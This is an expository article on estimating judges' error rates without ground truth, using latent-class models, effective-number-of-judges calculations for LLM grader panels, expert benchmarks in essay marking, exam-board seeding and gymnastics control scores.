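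Suppose judges K, L and M vote on 2,000 essays, half of which deserve to pass. K and L each fail 10% of the good essays and pass 10% of the bad ones. M also fails 10% of the good essays but passes 30% of the bad ones. The table below shows the expected votes if their errors are conditionally independent. The analyst sees only the first four columns.

| K | L | M | Essays | Deserve a pass | Deserve a fail |
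|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 732 | 729 | 3 |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 88 | 81 | 7 |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 108 | 81 | 27 |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 72 | 9 | 63 |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | 72 | 9 | 63 |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | 252 | 9 | 243 |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | 568 | 1 | 567 |

The analyst can start by treating the majority vote as the truth. M passes 252 of the 964 essays that the majority fails, so M's false-pass rate appears to be 26.1%, compared with 7.5% for K.

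These error rates then give the probability that each essay deserves to pass. If K and L pass an essay and M fails it, the probability is 95%. If K and M pass it and L fails it, the probability is 84%, because a pass from the lenient M is weaker evidence.

The analyst then recalculates the error rates, dividing each essay between good and bad according to its probability of being each. The 108 essays that only L failed count as about 90 good essays and 18 bad ones. This raises M's false-pass rate to 28.5% and K's to 8.8%. Repeating the two steps brings the rates to the correct values, 30% and 10%. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

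The majority vote made M look less lenient than M was, because M's own votes helped form the majority. The latent-class model removes this distortion, and its estimates don't depend on the panel's average severity. If a very lenient fourth judge joined, K's estimated false-pass rate would stay at about 10%, provided that judge's errors were also conditionally independent.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applied the same model to three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition. The second reader missed an estimated 36% of cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two. These are rough estimates, with standard errors between 11 and 17 percentage points, because so few men had the condition.

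### Counting the unknowns

Three judges voting pass or fail can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of essays with each pattern must add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. The model also has seven unknowns, which are two error rates for each judge and the share of essays that deserve to pass. Two judges give only three independent numbers for five unknowns, which is too few. Four judges give 15 for nine unknowns, and the extra six can help test the model.

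Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to manage with two tests. They apply both tests to people from two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, making six in total. The unknowns are two error rates for each test and the prevalence of the disease in each population, also six. For example, the share of people in population $g$ who test positive on both is

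$\theta_g(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2) + (1-\theta_g)\alpha_1\alpha_2$

where $\theta_g$ is the prevalence, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the tests' false-positive rates, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are their false-negative rates. The first product covers people with the disease whom both tests detect, and the second covers healthy people whom both tests wrongly call ill.

The design requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations. In an audit of two judges, the populations could be essays from two schools with different shares of good work. The estimates would be wrong if either judge were more lenient toward one school, which is a form of differential severity.

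Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine, using two populations: 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium study, and a false-negative rate of 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the tine. The sanatorium study also had results from both tests for 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux missed 3.0% of these patients and the tine missed 3.3%, close to the estimates.

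This check is encouraging, but it covers only false negatives. Hui and Walter consider conditional independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests don't obviously meet that condition, and neither do two judges who trained together.

Having enough numbers also doesn't guarantee precise estimates. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) describes an application of the Hui-Walter design to 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s, with the judge's opinion and the jury's verdict as the two tests. Juries acquitted an estimated 19% of guilty defendants, while judges would have acquitted an estimated 1%. The estimated rate at which judges would have convicted innocent people was zero, but its standard error was 40 percentage points, so the estimate was nearly uninformative.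 Judges and juries also hear the same evidence, so misleading evidence can cause both to make the same mistake.

### Why the limit on additive scores does not apply

Latent-class models escape the shift argument by making three assumptions that the additive model does not make.

The most important is conditional independence. It implies that judges' votes are related only because the judges are responding to the same true categories. Let $\pi$ be the share of essays that deserve to pass, and let $d_K$ be K's pass rate for good essays minus K's pass rate for bad ones. The covariance between K's and L's votes is then

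$\text{cov}(K, L) = \pi(1-\pi)\, d_K d_L$

and the three-way association between the votes of K, L and M is

$\pi(1-\pi)(1-2\pi)\, d_K d_L d_M$

The three pairwise covariances and the three-way association give four equations for $\pi$ and the three values of $d$. The judges' overall pass rates give the remaining three equations. In the example, $d$ is 0.8 for K and L, so their covariance should be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16. This matches the table, where 41% of essays pass with both K and L, 16 percentage points more than the 25% expected if their votes were unrelated. The three-way association is zero, which shows that exactly half the essays deserve to pass.

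In *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, Pepe and Janes (2007) derive formulas of this kind for three tests and conclude that the resulting estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

The model must also assume that judges do better than chance, because it would fit the votes equally well if the good and bad essays were swapped and every judge were usually wrong. Hui and Walter's equations have the same reversed solution, which Hui and Walter reject by assuming that the standard test has some practical value. This assumption is usually easy to accept.

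The assumption that items fall into true categories is harder to defend for essays. Suppose that essays deserve marks from 0 to 100, the pass mark is 50, and every judge is five points too lenient. The judges will tend to pass essays that deserve more than 45 and fail the rest. A latent-class model will then put the boundary between its two classes at about 45, so its estimates will not show the shared leniency. The zero point still comes from the judges and is as uncertain as before. Walter and Irwig point out that borderline cases also make errors cluster, because several judges are likely to misjudge the same ones.

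Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, examine what can be inferred without assuming conditional independence, using only how often each judge gives each score. Suppose an LLM grader passes 70% of one model's answers and 60% of another's. If the grader makes no errors, 70% and 60% of the answers are good. If it passes every good answer and half the bad ones, only 40% and 20% are good. The first model is better in both cases, but the share of its answers that are good is unknown. Vossler and colleagues prove that with two score levels, the ranking can be recovered if the grader treats all models alike and is more likely to pass good answers than bad ones. With three or more levels, even the ranking generally can't be recovered without further information, however large the dataset.

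### When all the judges pass the same bad items

Suppose 200 of the 732 essays that K, L and M all passed are fluent but wrong, and should have failed. This would not change the votes in the table, so the model's estimates would stay the same.

| | Model's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Essays that deserve to pass | 50% | 40% |
| K's false-pass rate | 10% | 25% |
| M's false-pass rate | 30% | 42% |
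| K's false-fail rate | 10% | 12.5% |

The model cannot distinguish the 200 fluent essays from good ones, because every judge passed both. It therefore puts them in the passing class and counts all three judges as correct. If a fourth judge rightly failed the 200, the model would probably count those votes as errors and make that judge look too severe.

Spencer explains why treating the model's classes as the true categories usually makes judges look more accurate than they are. The classes are the division of the items that best accounts for the votes, and they may differ from the true categories. The essays that truly deserve to fail can therefore come from both classes. K passes 10% of essays in the failing class and 90% in the passing class. If votes depend on the truth only through the classes, K's true false-pass rate is a weighted average of these figures, so it can't be below 10%.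 Spencer credits the result to earlier work by Uebersax and extends it to more complex models.

Spencer also gives two examples in which researchers could check the model against an accepted truth. In the first, 666 people took three tests for hearing impairment, and the model underestimated the false-positive and false-negative rates of all three. For one test, it estimated a false-positive rate of 12.9% and a false-negative rate of 15.9%, while comparison with a reference test gave 40.1% and 33.6%.

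In the second, 954 graduates of the University of Maryland answered three differently worded survey questions about poor grades. The model estimated that the first question, about ever getting a D or an F, missed 2.1% of those who had received one. According to the university's records, it missed 26.2%. People who forget or conceal a bad grade are likely to do so on every question, so their answers agree and the model treats those answers as true.

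The same problem affects comparisons between judges. Walter and Irwig warn that the second radiologist may have been less accurate than the other two or may have used different criteria, but that shared errors by the first and third could also explain the results. In that case, the second radiologist's apparent errors would partly reflect the other two radiologists' mistakes.

### How weakly the votes test the assumption

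With three judges, an analyst generally can't detect a failure of conditional independence from the votes, because the model's seven unknowns can usually reproduce the seven frequencies exactly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the assumption holds.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, studied models that replace conditional independence with a specific pattern of dependence between tests, which correspond to judges here. They found that choosing the wrong pattern can bias the estimates of error rates and prevalence. With few tests, models that assume different patterns can fit the data about equally well but give different error rates, so comparing their fit may not show which is right.

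Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, measured how often the usual checks work. They simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, the first two of which made related errors on people with the disease, and fitted a model that assumed independence. A standard plot of unexplained correlations identified the related pair in only 12% of the datasets. In 65%, it wrongly pointed to the third and fourth tests, whose errors were unrelated.

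The model typically overestimated the share of cases that the two related tests detected, with a median error of 9 percentage points. It also tended to underestimate how well the other two tests recognised healthy people. An auditor of four judges could therefore conclude that the two who share errors are the best on the panel, and then wrongly infer from the plot that the other two are the ones sharing errors. The checks were better at detecting that a problem existed than at locating it, and they detected one in 65% to 74% of the datasets.

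### The effective number of judges

When trusted labels are available, researchers can measure shared errors directly. For each judge and item, they record an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, then calculate the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges.

The average correlation shows how much independent information a panel contains. Suppose that $n$ judges' errors each have variance $v$ and that every pair has correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of their errors consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rv$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average error:

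$\dfrac{nv + n(n-1)rv}{n^2} = \dfrac{v}{n}\,[1 + (n-1)r]$

The average of $m$ independent judges would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

$m = \dfrac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$

As the correlation $r$ rises from 0 to 1, the effective number of judges falls from $n$ to 1. For any positive $r$, it cannot exceed $1/r$, however many judges join the panel.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each of 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of judges would give fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

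A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but voted independently, the majority was right 94.0% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli then tested whether better ways of combining the votes could close the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy raised it from 72.0% to 72.2%. The best result from either method across four datasets came on a task with two possible answers, where Dawid and Skene's method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap. A third method, which used the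 measured correlations, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a panel of five smaller models, each used with two prompts. By the formula, these ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three frontier models from different providers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

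Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee independence. In Kohli's data, the three most closely related pairs all came from different families. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models shared far fewer errors with smaller models than with one another. Adding five smaller models to six frontier models raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But this did not make up for the smaller models being weaker judges, and the mixed panel of 11 gave a less accurate majority vote (91.5%) than the three frontier models from different providers (93.3%).

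The effective number of judges doesn't measure common bias, because a constant bias doesn't affect correlations. Ten judges who all add five points to every score but otherwise err independently still count as ten effective judges.

These correlations also depend on trusted labels, because nobody can identify an error without knowing the right answer. Correlations between the votes themselves can't replace them, because judges' votes can correlate even when their errors don't. In the first version of the example, K's and L's votes have a correlation of 0.64, although their errors are unrelated, because both usually recognise good and bad essays. Kohli took the right answers from people's majority opinion, so a judge who correctly disagreed with that majority would count as wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the average correlation,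 but they warn that systematic errors in the labels could distort it.

### Invalid feedback that no model caught

The study of programming feedback by Jain and colleagues shows shared leniency in practice. Most models caught less than a quarter of the invalid items. The 14 models unanimously accepted 26% of the invalid items and unanimously rejected only 2%.

If each model independently caught a quarter of the invalid items, all 14 would miss only about 2% of them, and about 4% would be caught by at least half the models. But a majority vote caught 19.2%, so the models tended to catch and miss the same items. Nothing in their votes would let a latent-class model distinguish the invalid feedback that all 14 accepted from valid feedback.

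Jain and colleagues' main remedy uses human labels to estimate each validator's leniency. They assume that the share of model $i$'s feedback that validator $j$ accepts is

$g_i v_j^{+} + (1 - g_i)(1 - v_j^{-})$

where $g_i$ is the share of model $i$'s feedback that is valid, $v_j^{+}$ is the share of valid feedback that the validator accepts, and $v_j^{-}$ is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. A computer searches for the values that best fit the acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show.

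Acceptance rates alone cannot determine absolute quality because, as Vossler and colleagues explain, lenient validators judging worse writers can produce the same rates as strict validators judging better writers. With 14 models acting as both writers and validators, there are 196 acceptance rates and only 42 unknowns, but without labels the estimated share of valid feedback was still off by as much as 15.8 percentage points.

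Human labels for one writer's feedback made the method about as accurate as the best voting rule. With labels for five writers, the error for the sixth averaged 1.2 points. The fall from 15.8 to 1.2 somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because 15.8 is the largest of six errors and 1.2 is an average of six. The method also assumes that a validator is equally lenient towards every writer.

### Models that allow correlated errors

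If judges share errors, the model can include a term for each pair of judges that may err together. Alternatively, it can include a second unobserved variable, such as item difficulty, that affects several judges at once.

Simulations support modelling the dependence between errors when the analyst knows which errors are related. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that models with the correct pairs of related errors performed much better than models that assumed independence, although their accuracy varied. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, also a simulation study, found that allowing for dependence among people with the disease reduced precision only slightly, even when the dependence was weak or absent. It also found that wrongly assuming independence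 still gave much better estimates than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

It is hard to know which errors are related. Medical researchers can often work this out from biology. For example, two tests that detect antibodies may both miss patients who produce few of them. For language models, the results from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues show that a shared developer, the obvious clue, is a poor guide to which errors are related.

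Allowing errors to be related between every pair of judges adds one unknown per pair in each true category. With three judges, this raises the number of unknowns from seven to 13, while the data still supply only seven numbers. At least five judges are needed for the data to supply as many numbers as there are unknowns (31 each), and even that does not guarantee a unique answer. Okkaoglu and colleagues included every pair but pushed weak relationships towards zero. This worked reasonably well when errors were related in only one true category, but in more complex cases the calculations often failed to converge.

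Confounder-aware aggregation (CARE) is a version of this approach for language models used as judges. A confounder here is a factor other than quality, such as length, that moves several judges' scores together. According to Kohli, CARE's developers reported that modelling these correlations reduced errors in the combined scores by up to 25%. Kohli argues, without testing it, that CARE faces the same limit as other methods because models from different families share errors almost as much as models from the same family. That argument is not decisive, because every family could share a preference for long answers that a statistical model can still represent.

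Telling the confounder from quality is harder, and an analyst cannot do it from the scores alone. Assuming that quality has the stronger influence would be wrong for a panel that cares more about length.

A few verified answers can resolve uncertainty that remains when only the votes are available. According to a summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency, Albert and Dodd assumed in a follow-up study that the true disease status was known for a fraction of patients. Knowing it for even a small percentage made the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed pattern of dependence. An audit of judges can use the same approach if the verified answers come from a source that does not share the panel's errors.

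## Held-out experts as the reference for human judges

Latent-class models become much more trustworthy with a few verified answers. For essays and gymnastics routines, auditors usually get these from held-out experts, who are not among the judges being audited. The experts score a set of benchmark items. The operational judges, whose scores count in practice and are being audited, score the same items without knowing the experts' scores, and the auditor then analyses the differences.

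### Severity and accuracy

The average signed difference between a judge's scores and the experts' measures the judge's severity, while the average absolute difference measures accuracy. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, gives the example of a rater whose scores are all one point above the experts' on two essays and all one point below on two others. The signed average is zero, although none of the scores matches the experts'.

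Engelhard (1996), in *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Performance Assessments*, proposed a Rasch model for accuracy instead of for the scores themselves. The analyst records 1 when a rater's score matches the experts' and 0 when it does not. If $P$ is the probability of a match, the model is

$\ln\dfrac{P}{1-P} = \text{rater's accuracy} - \text{essay's difficulty} - \text{criterion's difficulty}$

Difficulty here means how hard an essay or criterion is to score accurately, not how hard the task was for the writer.

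Engelhard applied the model to 20 raters and 373 benchmark papers from a 1993 trial of Georgia's high-school graduation writing test. The raters differed significantly in accuracy, and some papers were easier to score accurately than others. A smaller example showed that the raters' ranking could change depending on which papers were used to test them.

*A tale of two models* (Engelhard, Wang and Wind, 2018) reports a later application in which 20 raters and a panel of three experts scored 100 essays by seventh-grade pupils. The raters matched the experts on 54% of scores for ideas and organisation and 72% of scores for language. For an essay of average difficulty, the model gives the most accurate rater a 64% chance of matching the experts on ideas and organisation and an 81% chance on language, compared with 45% and 67% for the least accurate rater.

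Even 100 essays did not separate the raters well. The reliability of the accuracy estimates was 0.47, so about half the variation between raters was estimation error. An examining body that dismissed the lowest-ranked rater on this evidence might be dismissing someone who ranked last by chance.

Counting matches, as in Wind's study, discards whether each miss was above or below the experts' score. Wang, Engelhard and Wolfe (2016) try to recover this direction in *Evaluating Rater Accuracy in Rater-Mediated Assessments Using an Unfolding Model*. In an unfolding model, the chance of a match is highest when the rater and the essay have the same position on a line, and it falls as they move apart in either direction. The analyst can then divide the misses into scores below the experts' and scores above them. An auditor who still has the original scores can get the direction from the sign of the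 difference between the rater's score and the experts'.

In *Rater-Mediated Listening Assessment*, Eckes (2020) measured raters' severity and accuracy separately for TestDaF, a German test for international students applying to universities. Nine raters and one expert marked 200 examinees' short answers to 15 listening questions as right or wrong. In routine marking, only one rater sees each answer, because the test's organisers assume trained raters hardly differ.

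The raters agreed with the expert on 92.8% of about 25,800 marks. Eckes fixed the expert's severity at 0 logits and found that the raters' severities ranged from −0.02 to 0.26 logits. Seven of the nine raters were significantly more severe than the expert. The most severe rater accepted 52% of the answers, while the expert accepted 57%.

Two raters diverged sharply from the model's predictions on one question. Rater 4 accepted 92 answers when the model predicted about 120, and rater 8 accepted 144 when it predicted about 125. The same question was the hardest of the 15 to score accurately, so the scoring guide may be part of the cause.

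The conclusion that most raters were too severe depends on trusting the expert. If Eckes had set the average of all ten people to zero, as analysts usually do, every severity would have fallen by 0.14 logits. Rater 2 would have been exactly neutral and the expert lenient, and the model would have fitted the marks equally well.

### The experts' own bias

As with any reference, the judge's average difference from the experts reflects the judge's bias minus the experts' own. Suppose the experts in World 1 of the running example are three points too lenient, so they give the three essays 63, 73 and 83.

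| | Average difference from the experts | Bias in World 1 | Bias in World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | +7 | +10 | 0 |
| Judge B | +2 | +5 | −5 |
| Judge C | +2 | +5 | −5 |
| Judge D | −3 | 0 | −10 |
| Experts | 0 | +3 | −7 |

In World 1, Judge D is accurate but looks three points too severe compared with the experts. The same scores also fit World 2, where Judge A is accurate and the experts are seven points too severe. To choose between the two worlds, the auditor needs a reason beyond the scores to think the experts' bias is small.

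#### Experts from the same pool

An examining body could pick five of its 100 markers at random, call them experts and keep them off the panel. If the 100 markers are five points too lenient on average, both the experts and any marker's colleagues on the panel will tend to be too lenient by the same amount. The expected difference between a marker's scores and those of either group is therefore the marker's bias minus five points.

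Experts chosen in this way therefore provide another leave-one-out consensus. If they outnumber the colleagues on the panel, the result is more precise, but a marker who is exactly right still looks five points too severe. One advantage of holding them out is that they can't have adjusted their scores to fit in with the panel.

#### How many experts

Experts differ from one another in severity, and scoring more items does not remove those differences. Suppose that their biases have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and their random errors have a standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. If $m$ experts each score the same $I$ items independently, their average score has a standard error of

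$\sqrt{\dfrac{\tau^2}{m} + \dfrac{\varepsilon^2}{mI}}$

around the average bias of all such experts. Let $\tau$ be 4 points and $\varepsilon$ be 6 points. With one expert and 100 essays, the standard error is 4.04 points. Ten times as many essays reduce it only to 4.00, while four experts who score the original 100 reduce it to 2.02. This error shifts every judge's result by the same amount, so it matters for absolute severity but not for relative severity.

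Eckes acknowledges that a group of experts would have been more reliable than one. Some verdicts were also close, even ignoring how that expert might differ from others. Rater 4's severity was 0.12 logits, with a standard error of 0.05. If the expert's position is equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07, so chance could explain the gap between the two.

Experts who confer before scoring may also provide less information than their number suggests. If two members of a three-person committee defer to the most senior, the committee's scores carry little more information than one person's. In Raczynski's study, four experts separately scored about 175 essays from a Georgia writing test, and an essay could serve as a benchmark only if at least three of them had given it the same score.

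Dropping those essays makes the benchmark scores more trustworthy, but it also makes the test easier for raters because it removes the essays on which the standard is least clear. Raters will probably be less accurate on ordinary essays than on the test.

Raczynski tested whether raters learn better alone or in groups. Sixty-two raters trained one way or the other and then scored 50 benchmark essays, and the two groups' results were equivalent. Both groups were learning the experts' standard, so any bias among the experts matters little for this comparison, though it would matter a great deal if Georgia wanted to know whether that standard was too harsh.

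### Seeded scripts and definitive marks

Wind observes that direct comparison with experts is often impossible during live scoring, but British exam boards do it on a very large scale. Ofqual (2025), England's exam regulator, reports that the boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts in the summer of 2025 to mark more than 17 million scripts.

*Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2016) describes how the boards monitor this marking on screen. Before marking starts, senior examiners select some candidates' answers and give each a "definitive" mark. The software mixes these answers, called seeds, into each examiner's work, typically as about 5% of the total. The examiner does not know which answers are seeds and cannot see the definitive marks. An examiner whose mark is within an agreed tolerance of the definitive mark carries on. Otherwise the board may offer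 guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking.

Seeding is secret, so it tests everyday marking better than a study in which judges know that researchers are watching. It also produces a great deal of data; Rhead and colleagues analysed about 11.8 million seeded marks from four boards. Researchers can also use the boards' marking records to study why accuracy varies, as Palermo (2022) did in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* with monitoring data from an American English test.

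A tolerance can hide a small constant bias. Suppose an examiner marks ten questions, each with a tolerance of one mark, and is one mark too severe on every question. The examiner passes every check, but a candidate whose whole script goes to that examiner loses ten marks. Averaging the signed differences would reveal the bias. Boards can also reduce its effect by sending each question to a different examiner, since some of the examiners' biases will then cancel.

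Rhead and colleagues examined signed differences. In the 2015 physics examinations, about 2.08 million of 2.19 million seeded marks equalled the definitive mark, 59,683 were below it, and 56,758 were above it. Rhead and colleagues conclude from this near-symmetry that the marking was not biased towards severity or leniency. More exactly, the ordinary examiners as a group applied the same standard as the senior examiners.

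The senior examiners' standard is harder to reproduce in subjects with longer answers. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that examiners had a 95% chance of agreeing with the definitive mark on a physics question but a 50% chance on an English one. High agreement on seeds can also be uninformative. Rhead and colleagues point out that when a question with a high maximum mark shows perfect agreement, its seeds may all have been blank answers.

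Another method is to have two randomly paired examiners mark the same long answer without seeing each other's marks. Some boards then award the higher mark, unless the two are too far apart. This may benefit candidates, but the higher mark would be a poor reference score. If two equally severe examiners gave an answer 12 and 15, the first would look three marks too severe and the second exactly right. Over many answers, every examiner would look severe on average.

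#### Who trained whom

The definitive mark usually comes from one or more senior examiners, often including the principal examiner, who is in charge of marking the paper. The boards keep no formal record of exactly who set each definitive mark. Rhead and colleagues had to assume that the way these marks were set introduced no bias.

The senior examiners also pass their standard on to the people they check. WJEC's *Marking quality assurance process*, a Welsh exam board's account of its procedures, describes a training conference followed by seeded marking. An examiner stopped by the board discusses the problem with a team leader or the principal examiner and must mark further items before resuming. Each correction brings the examiner closer to the senior examiners' standard, even if that standard is wrong.

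The government guide *How GCSE and A Level marking works* explains that examiners who mark work on paper send samples of their marking to a more senior examiner. If the senior examiner can see the first mark while checking it, the two marks are not independent.

In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues carried out a separate check for Ofqual on 23 exam papers from 2016 and 2017. For each paper they recruited a team, usually the principal examiner, two team leaders and five assistant examiners. Everyone on the team marked the same 100 scripts, with names and earlier annotations removed. They then compared each examiner's marks with the principal examiner's "definitive" marks and with the group's median, which they call the consensus.

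These conditions were good in several ways, but the principal examiner had a role at every stage. Before the main marking, the principal examiner compared the others' practice marks with the definitive ones, discussed differences where necessary and decided when each person could start. Afterwards, the principal examiner graded the quality of a sample of each person's marks. Holmes and colleagues excluded anyone with the lowest grade from the analysis.

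Across the 12 English language and literature papers, these exclusions removed 21 of the 79 examiners other than the principal examiners, compared with none of the 21 in mathematics. Some of the excluded examiners may have marked badly. But removing people because their marks differ from the principal examiner's will make the remaining marks agree better with the principal examiner, even if some of those removed were right.

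Across papers, the spread of marks in these studies correlated very highly with the spread in the boards' own seeding data. Holmes and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that both methods measure consistency. But because both rely on senior examiners' marks, the correlation is not evidence that the definitive marks are correct.

The same limit applies to comparisons over time. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that consistency on six-mark questions was relatively stable between 2013 and 2017, but the standard itself could still have changed.

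### Control scores in gymnastics

Gymnastics should be a good case for finding reference scores, because its rules specify a deduction for each fault. Execution judges mark a routine from 0 to 10, and the International Gymnastics Federation (FIG) can later check their marks against a control score, a mark produced from video for this purpose. In *Judging the Judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) describe a system they built with the FIG to evaluate its judges, give them feedback, choose the best for major events and detect cheating.

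Mercier and Heiniger's data cover 21 international and continental competitions between 2013 and 2016, including the Rio Olympics. Artistic gymnastics alone accounts for 11,940 performances and 78,696 marks. The federation lacked control scores for some performances and could not say how the existing ones had been produced, so Mercier and Heiniger used the median of all the available marks as the control score. These marks came from the ordinary panel and, where available, from reference judges, senior juries and video reviews.

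#### The marking score

Judges disagree less about excellent routines than about poor ones. An error of 0.3 on a routine worth 9.6 is therefore more unusual than the same error on one worth 5.0. Mercier and Heiniger allow for this by dividing each error by $\sigma(c_p)$, the typical size of errors on routines with the same control score $c_p$ on that apparatus. If $s_{pj}$ is judge $j$'s mark for performance $p$, the judge's marking score over $n$ performances is

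$M_j = \sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(\dfrac{s_{pj}-c_p}{\sigma(c_p)}\right)^2}$

A judge who always matches the control score gets 0, and a typical judge gets about 1. Squaring the differences from the control score removes their signs, so the marking score measures accuracy, not severity.

Pommel horse judges made larger errors than vault judges. Mercier and Heiniger calculated typical errors separately for each apparatus rather than conclude that pommel horse judges were worse. As a result, the average judge on each apparatus was rated about equally good. The federation considered it highly unlikely that pommel horse judges were less competent, but this cannot be confirmed from the marks. The method compares judges with one another, as Mercier and Heiniger acknowledge, so even if every judge on an apparatus were excellent, half would still rank below the median.

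The federation wanted more than a relative measure. It insisted that a judge who ranks every gymnast correctly but is always too generous is not a good judge, because that judge is misapplying the rules. Comparing scores with the panel median can reveal one such judge among accurate colleagues. But if most of the panel is too generous, the median is too high and the accurate judges look severe.

Female judges' marking scores in artistic gymnastics were about 15% better than male judges'. Women almost exclusively judged the women's events and men the men's, so the difference could reflect closer agreement among female judges rather than greater accuracy. The trampoline results are more informative because men and women had the same training and sat on the same panels. Women were more accurate there too, by a smaller margin.

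#### Reference judges

In every discipline except trampoline, panels at major competitions usually included two reference judges chosen by the federation. The other judges were drawn at random from accredited candidates nominated by national federations. In artistic and rhythmic gymnastics, the panel's score was the average of the middle three of five ordinary marks. If this differed too much from the average of the two reference marks, and the reference judges roughly agreed with each other, the final score was halfway between the two averages. Each reference mark then counted for a quarter of the final score, and each of the middle three ordinary marks for a sixth.

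The rule was based on the assumption that ordinary judges were sometimes incompetent or biased and that the reference judges could correct them. Mercier and Heiniger compared the two groups' marking scores in artistic gymnastics and found no significant difference (p = 0.18). In the other disciplines, the reference judges were either indistinguishable from the ordinary judges or worse.

The comparison has a weakness because it measured the reference judges against a median that included their own marks and those of a larger group of ordinary judges. If all five ordinary judges missed the same fault, two reference judges who noticed it would look too severe.

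If judges' errors are unrelated, more accurate judges should usually be closer to the median. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the reference judges did not make smaller individual errors. It is much weaker evidence about whether they could correct an error the ordinary judges shared.

Mercier and Heiniger recommended keeping the extra judges, because they make the panel larger and more robust, but removing their extra power. The federation's Technical Coordinator had recently proposed doing this when they wrote. Again measuring accuracy against the median, they also found that the outside panels and senior juries observing competitions were no more accurate than the ordinary judges.

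#### Reviews after the event

A committee for each discipline reviewed routines on video after a competition. Video gives reviewers time to find faults that live judges missed. However, the committees had between two and seven reviewers, who sometimes averaged their marks and sometimes discussed the routine and agreed on a single mark. Some reviewers might have been friends of the judges they were assessing and might have known the original marks.

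Knowing the original mark can hide the error a review is meant to find. If reviewers would have given a routine 8.0 but know the panel gave it 8.4, they may settle on 8.2. They would then conclude that the panel was 0.2 too generous, which is half the real difference. Mercier and Heiniger proposed clear guidelines for future reviews and warned that a judge with a poor result at one event may have been right while the others were wrong.

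### Whether experts can define the standard

Work psychologists have long disputed how much to trust expert scores. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) records a debate about managers' ratings of employees. Opponents of ratings point out that when one manager gives higher ratings than another, there may be no way to tell whether the managers' standards differ or their staff do.

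Researchers can rule out differences between the staff being rated by showing every rater the same performances, for example on video. They then measure accuracy against the pooled judgments of several experts. But those judgments are ratings too, so this "accuracy" is agreement between two groups of raters.

Opponents of ratings add that different measures of accuracy often have little relation to each other, and that measuring accuracy directly outside controlled experiments is prohibitively difficult. The second point applies better to managers than to examiners, because nobody can show an employee's whole year of work to a panel of experts, but an exam board can easily give the same script to hundreds of markers.

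Drawing on earlier work by Lorne Sulsky and William Balzer, Raczynski defends the use of experts by assuming that people who understand the skill being tested, the test and the proper use of the scale are likely to come closest to the true scores. Raczynski also notes that expertise is difficult to define. The Georgia experts had helped to develop the test and its scoring rules, so they probably understood the rules, but this does not mean that they were unbiased.

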